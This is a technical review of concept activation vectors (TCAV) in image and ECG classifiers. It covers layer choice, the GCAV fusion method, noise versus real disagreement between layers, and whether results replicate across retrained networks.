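The smooth score requires sensitivities that are close to normally distributed and a good estimate of Σ. Difference of means meets both conditions fairly easily. A trained classifier has no comparably simple formula for Σ, and estimating it by retraining on resampled data would use up much of the computation that a single vector saves. Interpreting α† as a probability also assumes that all values of μ were equally plausible beforehand. For most concepts and classes, an effect close to zero is more plausible than a large one, so α† is probably somewhat overconfident.

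With difference of means, there is a strong argument for using one vector. If the assumptions hold, α* gives the score that many runs would average to, with less noise and less computation. An analyst who thinks this score is too close to 0.5 can use α† instead. With trained classifiers, the evidence favours several runs, because the plateau in their scores seems to come partly from the training, and nobody has shown that α-TCAV removes it. The bird experiment covers one network and one estimator.

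Wenkmann and Garreau use the same concept examples in every run, while Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets of examples as random, and their τ can include a term for the concept examples. Including this term makes the smooth score more conservative when there are few concept examples. The analyst has to leave it out for a fair comparison with runs that share their concept examples.

A single vector also doesn't provide the set of scores needed for the t-test that Kim and colleagues proposed. Schnoor and colleagues warn against treating the inputs of a class as independent when estimating the uncertainty of the class score, because the results for those inputs all depend on the same CAV. Redrawing the examples and recomputing the smooth score is one way around this, but it brings back some of the computation of repeated runs.

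### A precise score for a confounded direction

The bird photographs also show a problem that more runs and smoother scores can't solve. An attribute such as a wing colour is common in some species and absent in others, so a difference of means for the attribute partly reflects which species are in each group.

Schnoor and colleagues compared their scores with two reference directions. The pooled direction is the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. The species-balanced direction is the same difference computed within each species, then averaged over species. For some combinations of attribute and class, the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity differed considerably between the two directions.

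The evaluation measured how closely each picture's score matched the sign of its sensitivity along each reference. The α† score did best against the pooled reference, while α* was generally more robust against the species-balanced one. A score of 0.95 from α† is therefore a well-founded probability for the pooled direction, but it can be too high for the attribute itself.

More data did not fix this. For some of the smooth scores, the squared error of the class score against the species-balanced reference rose modestly as the budget grew from 40 to 400. The scores became more precise around the pooled direction, so the gap between the two directions accounted for more of the remaining error. Averaging over many runs does not fix it either, because every run draws from the same mixture of species.

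## How do researchers choose a layer, and do their rules work?

More runs and smoother scores reduce the noise at one layer, but the analyst still has to choose which layer to use. Published studies use several rules for this, and some don't report one.

### What studies and software do

Kim and colleagues tested every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three blocks of Inception V3. They plotted the scores by layer and interpreted scores near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. The texture concept "striped" influenced the zebra scores in earlier layers, while a race concept gave a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" closer to the output.

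Captum's tutorial tests three neighbouring blocks of GoogLeNet's nine (inception4c, 4d and 4e) and does not explain the choice. Anyone adapting the code to another network has to choose layers without guidance.

Some applied studies use a single layer. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) trained 20 CAVs for each of several features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. They used one block of Inception v4, mixed_6h, and did not explain why they chose that block. The scores matched the medical literature, with irregular streaks counting towards melanoma and regular ones towards harmless moles. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether other blocks would have given the same scores.

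Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, used only the embedding, the list of numbers that feeds the final classifier. They did not compare it with other layers, but their method needs this one. The method turns the embedding into concept scores and trains a new classifier on them. People can then instruct this classifier to ignore a concept. In one test, every melanoma in the training set had dark corners. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 61% for the original network and 83% for the new classifier once it was instructed to ignore dark corners.

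Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision. Almost none checked whether layers agree, whether a CAV also represents related concepts, or whether it depends on the concept's position in the picture. The few that did created CAVs in several layers. The review names six papers that could have benefited from checking agreement between layers, including those by Yan and Lucieri and others on breast cancer and standard image datasets. These are examples, so they don't show what share of all studies rely on one layer.

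Some newer papers give a reason for choosing a late layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the penultimate layer to find CAVs for confounders, features that happen to accompany a class, on the grounds that deeper layers often extract and separate high-level concepts. *TPCAV*, which adapts the method to genomics models, describes a layer close to the output as the typical choice, because concepts usually represent features that a network learns relatively late. Rahman and colleagues used one middle and one last layer in each of their melanoma classifiers.

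### The layer with the most accurate concept classifier

An analyst can train the concept classifier at every layer and keep the layer where it is most accurate on held-out examples. Kim and colleagues used these accuracies to estimate where in a network each concept is learned. Accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose with depth, while accuracy for colours was high throughout, so the rule does not identify a clear best layer for colours.

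High accuracy means a linear classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations, but the model's prediction may not depend on it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if the picture contains a ruler and 0 otherwise, and the second measures how irregular the lesion is. If the melanoma logit is 3 times the second unit, a ruler classifier can be 100% accurate with the CAV (1, 0). The gradient is (0, 3) for every picture, so the sensitivity is always zero. A CAV trained on real examples would have a small random second entry, and the sign of that entry alone would determine the score.

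Nicolson and colleagues found contradictory scores for "cross" and "striped" in layers where the classifiers were above 93% and 96% accurate, so accuracy could not resolve either contradiction.

Small test sets can also make it hard to tell which layer is best. Yan and colleagues report accuracies of 62.5% to 77.5% for 12 clinical concepts, and nearly all the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test images per concept. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error would then be about 7 points. If eight layers were all 70% accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 80%. The errors are probably correlated because the layers share test images, which makes the effect smaller, but one layer could still score highest by chance.

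Accuracy is more useful for ruling layers out, since a CAV means little at a layer where the classifier can't detect the concept. Nicolson and colleagues kept CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy in their main experiments, which excluded an early layer of their small network. Lucieri and colleagues used a 55% threshold for one of their datasets. A 90% threshold would have excluded every clinical concept in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma example, so a threshold that works for concepts like stripes may leave no medical concepts to test.

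### The last layer before the output

Nicolson and colleagues give two reasons for preferring late layers. Earlier activations may contain more information that is irrelevant to the prediction, and later representations can be more complex, which suits complex concepts. In their networks, classifier accuracy tended to rise with depth. This supports choosing a late layer, but the last layer has a problem that the others don't.

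In networks such as ResNet-50, only average pooling and a linear output follow the last convolutional block. Suppose the block has P positions and several channels. Write a_pc for the activation at position p in channel c, and w_c for the class's output weight for that channel. The logit is

logit = Σ_c w_c × (1/P) Σ_p a_pc + b,

where b is a constant. Its derivative with respect to any single activation a_pc is w_c/P. This expression contains no activations, so the gradient is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the CAV and summing gives

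S = w · v̄,

where v̄ is the CAV averaged over positions, with one entry per channel. Since S does not depend on the picture, the whole class has the same sensitivity, and one run can only score 0 or 1.

Take two channels with output weights (2, −1), and three runs with different random examples:

| Run | Averaged CAV, v̄ | Sensitivity of every picture | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.20 | 1 |
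| 2 | (0.20, 0.45) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.30) | 0.40 | 1 |

The multi-run score is 2/3, the share of runs in which w · v̄ is positive. It does not mean that the concept raises the logit for two thirds of the pictures, as it would under the usual definition, and it would be the same with 50 zebra pictures or 5,000.

This share also depends on the number of random examples per run, as it does for a single input in the Gaussian model of Schnoor and colleagues. Here the model applies to the whole class at once, so with enough random examples, any concept with a nonzero average effect, however weak, scores 0 or 1.

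Kim and colleagues' charts include layers of this kind, since pooling and a linear output follow the last blocks of GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They observed that the race concept's signal grew stronger towards the output, which may partly reflect how the score works in these layers.

The same applies to layer4, the last stage of ResNet-50, in Rahman and colleagues' audit. They used 20 runs per concept, so a mean score there can only be a multiple of 0.05, and several concepts can easily tie at 1. They broke ties for the highest mean score by comparing the average cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which recovers some of the information that counting signs discards.

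For the transformers in the audit, Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over all sequence elements to train the CAV, and summed the gradient over the same elements. In a standard vision transformer, the output after the last block depends only on the summary element, so the patches have zero gradient there. If these networks have the standard output, the CAV at that layer mostly reflects the patches, while the gradient comes only from the summary element. This mismatch may have contributed to TCAV's failure on all four transformers, though it would not affect the middle block in the same way.

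One advantage of the last layer is that the logit is linear in its activations, so adding t times the CAV changes the logit by exactly t × (w · v̄) for every picture. At earlier layers, the sensitivity only describes the effect of very small steps. Analysts who use the last layer should report the mean and spread of w · v̄ over the runs instead of the share of positive signs. Neither measure can show whether stripes matter more for some zebras than others, because w · v̄ is the same for every picture.

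### A conventional layer for the architecture

Using the same layer as earlier studies makes results easier to compare and fixes the choice before anyone sees the scores. However, the skin-lesion studies above follow no shared convention. They use a middle-to-late block of Inception v4, the embedding before the classifier, and pairs of layers from three architectures.

Choosing a layer by architecture alone would also leave out the concept and the purpose of the analysis. *Ensuring medical AI safety* tests CAVs from different layers of VGG16 and ResNet-50 on two artefacts with known locations in each image, a timestamp and the circular edge of a microscope's field of view. The test multiplies the activations by the CAV, traces the result back to the pixels, and measures how much of it falls inside the artefact. Middle layers worked better for timestamps and earlier layers for the microscope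 edge.

The best layer for locating an artefact could also differ from the best layer for retrieving the pictures that contain it. Always using the penultimate layer would have been a poor choice for locating either artefact. These tests measure location and retrieval, so they don't show which layer gives the most faithful TCAV score.

### Several layers side by side

Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs for multiple layers. They illustrate this with a task similar to the one used by Yan and colleagues, whose dataset is not public. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and it ranked a random melanoma above a random non-melanoma lesion 91% of the time.

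For the concepts, Yan and colleagues used derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion pictures in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. They labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand as possible confounders. They trained 30 CAVs per concept at each layer, each with 70 images of the concept and a different random seed for the comparison images. They did not compute TCAV scores, so this example tests the layer choice under a different use of CAVs.

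| Concepts | Classifier accuracy | Scores across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, against random images | 50–65% | Many agree |
| Clinical, against images without the feature | 60–75% | Many agree |
| Confounders | 80–90% | Often not significant |
| Confounders, with randomly flipped images | Higher than without flips | Significant at more layers, but contradictory for "ruler" |

The irregular clinical features had high scores for melanoma across layers, as a dermatologist would expect, but Nicolson and colleagues did not trust the vectors for these features. The confounder classifiers were more accurate, though their scores were less conclusive. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied so much between runs that they call the evidence weak. They drew no conclusion about rulers.

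The example also counts against always preferring late layers. CAVs for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate with depth. To see which parts of the picture a CAV depends on, Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of its entries at each grid position. In earlier layers, the CAVs for dark corners had large entries in the corners, but this pattern faded in later layers. An analyst who tested only the last blocks would have examined these two suspected confounders in the layers where the CAVs represented them worst.

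Plotting several layers can show that they disagree, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent tests. The layers belong to the same network and use the same 70 concept images, so a bias in those images affects every layer. Adjacent layers are especially likely to agree, so high scores at Captum's three neighbouring blocks provide little evidence about the rest of GoogLeNet.

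Reporting only the combined result can also hide differences between layers. Rahman and colleagues computed a ratio from negative controls, which are tests where the method should find no effect. The ratio was 0.65 for the middle layers, 0.90 for the last layers and 0.834 for both together.

Choosing the layer after seeing the scores makes false findings more likely because each extra layer is another chance for a spurious result to pass the test. With eight independent layers and a threshold of 0.05, at least one would pass by luck 34% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the figure would usually be lower, but the analyst can't know by how much without further tests. The same problem arises if an analyst tries several layers and keeps the one whose scores match medical knowledge, because the match is then partly a result of the selection.

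### Matching the choice to the question

Some questions concern a single layer. Yan and colleagues wanted to replace the classifier that reads the embedding, so the embedding was the right place for their CAVs. Someone who wants to steer a network by changing the activations at a certain block should test that block. If several layers could work, the analyst can compare them on examples with known answers, as in the tests with timestamps, and then measure the chosen layer's performance on different examples. The conclusion should name the layer, as in "adding the stripe vector at layer4.1 raises the tiger logit," which a test at one layer can support.

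The claim that a network uses stripes to recognise tigers is about the whole model, so a score from one layer is not enough to support it. For a defensible test, researchers would choose in advance a set of layers spread over the depth of the network and a minimum classifier accuracy for each layer. They would report every layer, including those that fall below the minimum, and correct the significance tests for multiple comparisons. The last convolutional block needs separate treatment if only linear steps follow it, because its score then measures agreement between runs instead of the share of pictures for which the concept raises the class score.

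If the remaining layers agree, the claim has some support, provided the CAVs represent the concept. If they disagree, it is sensible to follow Nicolson and colleagues' treatment of "ruler" and report the result as inconclusive. Methods such as GCAV try to merge CAVs across layers instead, but merging can't correct CAVs that represent the concept badly.

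## Can several layers be combined into one score?

The simplest way to get one score for the whole network is to average the scores from several layers. Suppose stripes score 0.9 for "zebra" at one layer and 0.1 at another. The average is 0.5, which is also the usual null score. A reader who sees only the average would conclude that stripes don't matter for "zebra", although they have strong effects in opposite directions at the two layers.

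### Averages, majorities and ranges

The table compares three summaries for four invented concepts, each with scores at four layers.

| Concept | Scores | Mean | Layers above 0.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.44 | 3 of 4 | 0.45 |
| D | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.85 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 |

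Only the range distinguishes A from B. A majority vote on the signs preserves the direction of the effect and is robust to one faulty layer, but it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. The layer consistency score of Nicolson and colleagues has the same limit. For C, the majority suggests a positive effect and the mean a negative one. The range measures only how much the layers disagree, so it doesn't distinguish C from D.

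The mean also depends on which layers are included. GoogLeNet has nine blocks, five of them in its fourth stage, so a plain average over blocks gives that stage more than half the weight. Including the last block mixes two quantities, because a score there is a share of runs, while a score elsewhere is mostly a share of pictures.

Averaging makes sense when the layers measure the same quantity with independent noise. If each layer has ten independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two layers' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.09. Mean scores of 0.62 and 0.55 could then reflect the same value, but 0.9 and 0.1 are about nine standard errors apart.

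### How GCAV builds one vector for all layers

The Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), presented by He and colleagues at ICCV 2025, merges vectors instead of scores. It combines a concept's CAVs from all layers into one short vector, then maps that vector back into each layer. Applying the usual TCAV procedure to the mapped vectors gives TGCAV scores. Training has three consecutive stages.

The first stage gives all CAVs the same length. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, a pair of small networks of which one (the encoder) compresses a vector and the other (the decoder) reconstructs it. The compressed vector, or embedding, has 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 and 2,048 for ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet-50. For a CAV x and its reconstruction x̃, training minimises

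1 − cos(x̃, x),

where cos is the cosine similarity. This ignores the vector's length, which doesn't affect a TCAV score. At a GoogLeNet block with 100,352 activations, the encoder's first step alone has about 411 million weights, while ten random sets yield ten CAVs per concept. An encoder of that size could memorise its training vectors, and He and colleagues don't describe a test on concepts it had never seen.

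The second stage aligns the layers by contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching items similar embeddings and non-matching items different ones. Matching items here are CAVs for the same concept from different layers. The non-matching item for a striped CAV is a CAV from the same layer that separates two random sets. For an embedding z, its match z⁺ and its non-matches z⁻, the contrastive loss is

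−log [ e^(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / (e^(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(z, z⁻)/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.5, one non-match at similarity 0.2 and a match at 0.8, the loss is 0.26. If the match were also at 0.2, it would be 0.69. A consistency term with three times the weight penalises embeddings that move away from their originals.

The third stage fuses the aligned embeddings. An attention module, which computes how much weight each layer's embedding should get, processes them together, and the average over layers becomes the GCAV. Each layer's decoder then turns the GCAV into a vector ṽ_l for layer l, which gives a TCAV score s_l. The loss is

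λ_var × Var(s₁, …, s_L) + λ_cons × [1 − cos(ṽ_l, v_l)],

where v_l is the decoder's output for layer l's own embedding, and He and colleagues average the second term over the layers. The first term penalises differences between the layers' scores, and the second keeps the fused vector close to the original ones. He and colleagues set λ_var to three times λ_cons. Counting signs gives no useful slope for training, so they replace the count with a smooth function that grows steeper as training goes on.

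The weights determine how far the vectors can turn to make the scores agree. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16, which adds 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 to the loss. Removing the disagreement therefore lowers the total loss as long as the average cosine with the original vectors stays above 0.52, so the vectors can turn by up to about 59 degrees. With equal weights, the limit would be 33 degrees. In the worked example with four zebra pictures, a turn of 3 degrees was enough to flip picture C.

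The variance term uses scores for a class, so the fusion needs pictures of that class and their gradients. A fused vector for stripes can therefore differ between zebras and tigers, whereas an ordinary striped CAV is the same for both classes. He and colleagues don't say whether they trained the fusion and computed the final scores on different zebra pictures.

### Results on three ImageNet networks

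He and colleagues tested GCAV on GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. They used 50 pictures per concept from Broden and ten random sets of 50 ImageNet pictures. They tested three texture concepts for each of three classes (spider web, zebra and honeycomb), which gives 27 combinations of network, class and concept.

The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 combinations, ten of which are shown in the table. On average, it fell from 0.168 to 0.053 in GoogLeNet, from 0.096 to 0.045 in ResNet50V2 and from 0.108 to 0.034 in MobileNetV2.

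| Network and class | Concept | Mean, TCAV | Mean, TGCAV | Std. dev., TCAV | Std. dev., TGCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, zebra | dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet, zebra | striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet, zebra | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet, honeycomb | honeycombed | 0.836 | 0.897 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| ResNet50V2, zebra | striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
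| ResNet50V2, zebra | zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2, zebra | striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2, zebra | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2, honeycomb | honeycombed | 0.572 | 0.511 | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| MobileNetV2, honeycomb | stratified | 0.474 | 0.508 | 0.066 | 0.017 |

The largest proportional drop in spread, 91%, was for "dotted" and zebra in GoogLeNet. The spread fell by only about a quarter for "honeycombed" in GoogLeNet and hardly at all for "zigzagged" in ResNet50V2, where the layers already agreed fairly well. In a further test with 500 pictures per concept, the spread for "bird" and the class "robin" fell from 0.132 to 0.102.

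He and colleagues also report a range ratio, defined as (max − min)/max over the layers' scores. For scores between 0 and 1 this can't exceed 1, yet four of the TCAV entries do, the highest being 1.576 for "dotted" in GoogLeNet. Dividing by the mean instead of the maximum could produce such values, but it would not explain the fused scores for "car" and the class "cab", which have a range ratio of 0.103 and a standard deviation of 0.098. Under either formula their range is at most 0.103, and a standard deviation can't be much more than half the range. The standard deviations are therefore safer to compare.

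One experiment tests resistance to an attack rather than spread. He and colleagues used the attack from *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* to alter the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one late GoogLeNet block, mixed5a, resembled those of striped pictures. At that block, the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebra rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused TGCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, TCAV rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and TGCAV from 0.37 to 0.53. The fused score resisted the attack better but was still affected, and the test covers only one concept and class. They also mapped where each concept appears in a picture. The fused maps kept more closely to the zebra's body, but this evidence is a few examples judged by eye.

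### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

GCAV's fusion stage minimises the variance of the scores across layers, and the main evidence for GCAV is that this variance is low. A score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 at every layer would give zero variance, so low variance can't show which score is right. When He and colleagues removed the consistency terms, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer.

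Their own variations for "striped" and zebra in GoogLeNet show how much depends on the weights.

| Version | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV as published (variance to consistency 3:1) | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Variance to consistency 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| Variance to consistency 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| Contrastive to consistency 1:1 (published: 1:3) | 0.643 | 0.107 |
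| Contrastive to consistency 3:1 | 0.510 | 0.143 |
| Without the alignment stage | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| Without the fusion stage | 0.672 | 0.220 |

With equal weights on variance and consistency, the layers disagree almost as much as in ordinary TCAV, and with the weights reversed they disagree slightly more. Compression and alignment alone also leave more disagreement than ordinary TCAV, so most of the stability comes from a heavy penalty on variance. The mean score for stripes ranges from 0.510 to 0.844 across these versions. An analyst who uses GCAV to avoid choosing a layer therefore has to choose loss weights instead, and that choice matters about as much.

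Agreement also seems to reduce the separation between concepts. Without the alignment stage, "striped" scored 0.844 and "dotted" 0.299, a gap of 0.545. The published version has a much lower spread, but its gap is 0.326, about the same as the 0.320 of ordinary TCAV.

The class names allow a rough check on accuracy, since one would expect "cobwebbed" to score highest for spider webs, "striped" for zebras and "honeycombed" for honeycombs. With the plain average of TCAV scores over layers, the expected concept scores highest in eight of the nine combinations of network and class. With the fused scores, it does so in seven, because "striped" and "zigzagged" tie at 0.597 for zebras in ResNet50V2. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" beats "striped" for zebras under both methods, although He and colleagues name it as an irrelevant concept for that class. Fusion also shrinks the lead of "honeycombed" over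 "stratified" in MobileNetV2 from 0.098 to 0.003. It helps in GoogLeNet, where the lead of "striped" over "zigzagged" grows from 0.136 to 0.196.

The ties may arise because no term in any of the three training stages directly keeps two concepts apart. He and colleagues describe the fusion stage's consistency term as separating concepts, but it compares each fused vector only with its own originals. The contrastive stage uses random CAVs as the non-matching items and never contrasts "striped" with "zigzagged". Adding CAVs for other concepts to the non-matching items would be a simple change to test.

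Testing accuracy requires networks for which the answer is known. Kim and colleagues built an approximate test by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the picture, and replacing some of the names with random words. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much each network relied on the image, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. Elements could also be used, because its links between concepts and classes are known. Fused scores that matched the known answers more often than a plain average over layers would be evidence for GCAV. He and colleagues did not run such a test, and no independent evaluation of GCAV seems to have appeared.

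### Other ways to use several layers

Researchers have combined layers of language models to detect concepts. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a predictor for the concept on each layer's activations and extract one or more directions from it. They project the activations onto these directions, join the projections from all layers into one list and train a final predictor on that list. Testing on labelled texts outside the training set then shows whether combining layers helped.

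On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting false statements made by language models, combining the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 93.8% accuracy, against 92.8% for the best single layer. On HaluEval-Wild, which involves sorting user questions into six categories, the best single layer reached 70.2% and the best combination 66.7%, each with an uncertainty of 5 to 6 points. So combining layers doesn't always help, even when the final predictor can learn which layers to ignore. This way of measuring accuracy doesn't transfer directly to TCAV, because it relies on labels for whether a concept is present in a text, and there are no such labels for how much a network relies on a concept like stripes.

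Another option is to select a layer for each concept. *CE-FAM* (2025) removes a layer's most important channels one by one and records how far the prediction of the concept falls. It treats the layer with the largest effect as the most relevant. This rule identifies the layer that matters most for recognising the concept, so, like classifier accuracy, it may pick a layer whose stripe information has little effect on the "zebra" prediction.

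Aslam and colleagues propose using the penultimate layer as a stand-in for the last five layers. At the penultimate layer, all pictures have the same sensitivity, so one dot product replaces the gradient computations. This saved 13 to 32% of the running time in their tests. For complex tasks like ImageNet, they recommend the support vector machine over the difference of means because its scores at earlier layers agree better with its scores at the penultimate layer. An analyst who chooses the classifier for this agreement cannot also cite the agreement as evidence that the stand-in is accurate.

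Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the model instead. Their networks let analysts trace a concept's contribution to the logit from any layer. Contributions to the same logit share a unit, so analysts can compare layers without forcing them to agree. However, this doesn't help explain an existing network.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

He and colleagues treat disagreement between layers as a defect of TCAV. *ICON decomposition* (2026) also lists inconsistent scores at adjacent layers among the instabilities of CAV-based methods. Aslam and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, because they attribute much of the disagreement to the classifier. Switching from the support vector machine to the difference of means lowered the average standard deviation of their scores in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For the skin-lesion ResNet-50,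 the average fell from 0.268 to 0.111, and the layers also agreed more closely.

The opposite view is that layers differ because they represent different things, so combining their scores discards the differences between them. Kim and colleagues interpret how scores change with depth as a sign of where a concept acts, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. Results from Schmalwasser and colleagues give this view some support. They scored concepts at every GoogLeNet layer with both FastCAV and a support vector machine, and both methods ranked "polka dotted" as the most important concept in the earlier layers. This agreement makes the pattern unlikely to be an artifact of one method, though a bias in the concept pictures would affect both.

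Aslam and colleagues' ImageNet results also fit this second view. In ResNet-50, replacing the support vector machine with the difference of means cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.134 to 0.047, but the scores at layer3.4 then agreed less with those at the penultimate layer. If noise were the main cause of the disagreement, they should have agreed more.

The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread across layers could be noise. If each layer's score is an average over the ten random sets, its noise is the standard deviation of a single run divided by √10. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, noise alone could produce the spread of 0.218 across layers only if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.69, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Chance in the random sets therefore can't account for that spread. For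 the three zebra concepts in ResNet50V2, single runs would need a standard deviation of only 0.16 to 0.23, which is realistic for a support vector machine, so there may be little real disagreement between layers to remove.

GCAV's penalty treats both cases alike. It brings the layers' scores together but can't make the layers strictly equivalent, because the linear-plus-periodic theorem rules that out for most networks.

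The spurious scores that motivated GCAV may come from the choice of pictures. At the GoogLeNet block mixed4e, every concept He and colleagues tested scored high for zebra. Their concept pictures are all textures, and the random pictures are ordinary photographs, so each CAV at that block may partly separate textures from photographs. Relative CAVs, which use the other textures as the comparison set, would cancel much of that shared part. Kim and colleagues used a significance test to remove a high score for "dotted" at another block, but He and colleagues report no such test.

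Changing the number of random examples per run would separate the two explanations more directly. With difference of means, the noise from the random examples shrinks as the sets grow. If the disagreement between layers shrinks too, it is noise, and averaging the layers loses little information. A combined score would hide any disagreement that stays the same at 50, 500 and 5,000 examples, which comes from the layers or the concept pictures.

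## What should a study repeat and report?

How much a study has to repeat depends on the claim it makes. A hospital that audits the melanoma classifier it already uses has one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't need to test other trained copies. A researcher who writes that ResNet-50 relies on stripes to recognise zebras is making a claim about every copy that the same training recipe would produce, and tests on one copy can't support that.

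The table lists four claims, from narrow to broad. Each needs the repeats in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Claim about stripes and zebras | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for these striped pictures, at this layer | Draw new random examples | Concept examples, layer, network |
| Holds for stripes in general, at this layer | Resample the concept examples | Layer, network |
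| Holds for this network | Test several layers | Network |
| Holds for this architecture and training recipe | Retrain with new network seeds | Architecture, training data |

The significance test in the standard procedure covers only the first row.

### Redrawing the examples

A single CAV can have accidental features that disappear when many CAVs are averaged. Nicolson and colleagues measured the size of the entries of "striped" CAVs at each grid position in layer4.1 of ResNet-50. Each CAV had an uneven pattern that changed with the random examples, but the average over many CAVs was uniform. An analyst with only one CAV might conclude that the network responds to stripes mainly in one corner of the picture.

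If a study's claim extends beyond the particular concept pictures it used, those need resampling too. With 60 striped pictures, each run can draw 60 of them with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the scores then estimates how much the result would change with another 60 pictures of the same kind. More runs measure this spread more precisely but don't reduce it, because all the runs depend on the same 60 pictures. Resampling also can't reveal a bias that all the pictures share, for example if they are all close-ups of fabric.

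### Retraining the network

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested what happens to TCAV results with a new network. They trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The data were 84 roughly day-long recordings, cut into ten-second windows. On patients outside the training data, the network ranked a random window with atrial fibrillation above a random one without it 97.6% of the time.

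They took three concepts from the dataset's annotations: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the time between a window and the nearest change of rhythm. They tested each concept at the outputs of the second, third and fourth of the network's four residual blocks. For each pair of concept and block, they trained 200 logistic-regression CAVs, each on a new sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, and compared the scores with those of 200 null CAVs. They corrected the significance tests for making nine comparisons.

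Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might simply separate the two diagnoses. Jennah and colleagues therefore rebuilt every CAV from windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their sign and significance, one changed sign, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies with new network seeds on the same patient split and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows the sign of each result relative to the null score, with nonsignificant results in parentheses.

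| Concept | Block | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 7 | Seed 999 | Seed 2024 | Authors' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 2 | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | 3 | − | − | + | + | (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | 4 | + | (−) | + | (−) | + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | 2 | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | 3 | − | − | + | + | + | Reversal |
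| Ectopic beats | 4 | + | (−) | + | + | + | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | 2 | + | − | − | − | + | Reversal |
| Rhythm change | 3 | (−) | − | − | − | − | Replicates |
| Rhythm change | 4 | − | (+) | − | + | + | Reversal |

The network trained with seed 42 is the reference. A result replicates if it is significant with the same sign in all five networks. It reverses if it is significant in the reference network and significant with the opposite sign in at least one other. Any other result is inconclusive. Jennah and colleagues count three replicated results, four reversals and two inconclusive ones. But by their own rule, the rhythm-change result at block 3 is inconclusive because it isn't significant in the reference network. The correct count is two replicated, four reversed and three inconclusive.

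They make a second slip when they check a stricter rule, which requires at least three dissenting networks for a reversal. They write that only one reversal would remain, but their table has two (ectopic beats at block 3 and rhythm change at block 2).

The rule is also asymmetric, since one opposing network is enough for a reversal but replication needs all five. Jennah and colleagues therefore treat the number of reversals as a warning, not an estimate of how common reversals are. Counting pairs of networks avoids both the asymmetry and the choice of reference. Comparing ten pairs of networks on each of the nine results gives 90 comparisons. Both networks have significant scores in 67 of them, with the same sign in 47 and opposite signs in 20. Two researchers who each trained one copy and tested the same concept at the same block would have reached opposite, significant conclusions 22% of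 the time.

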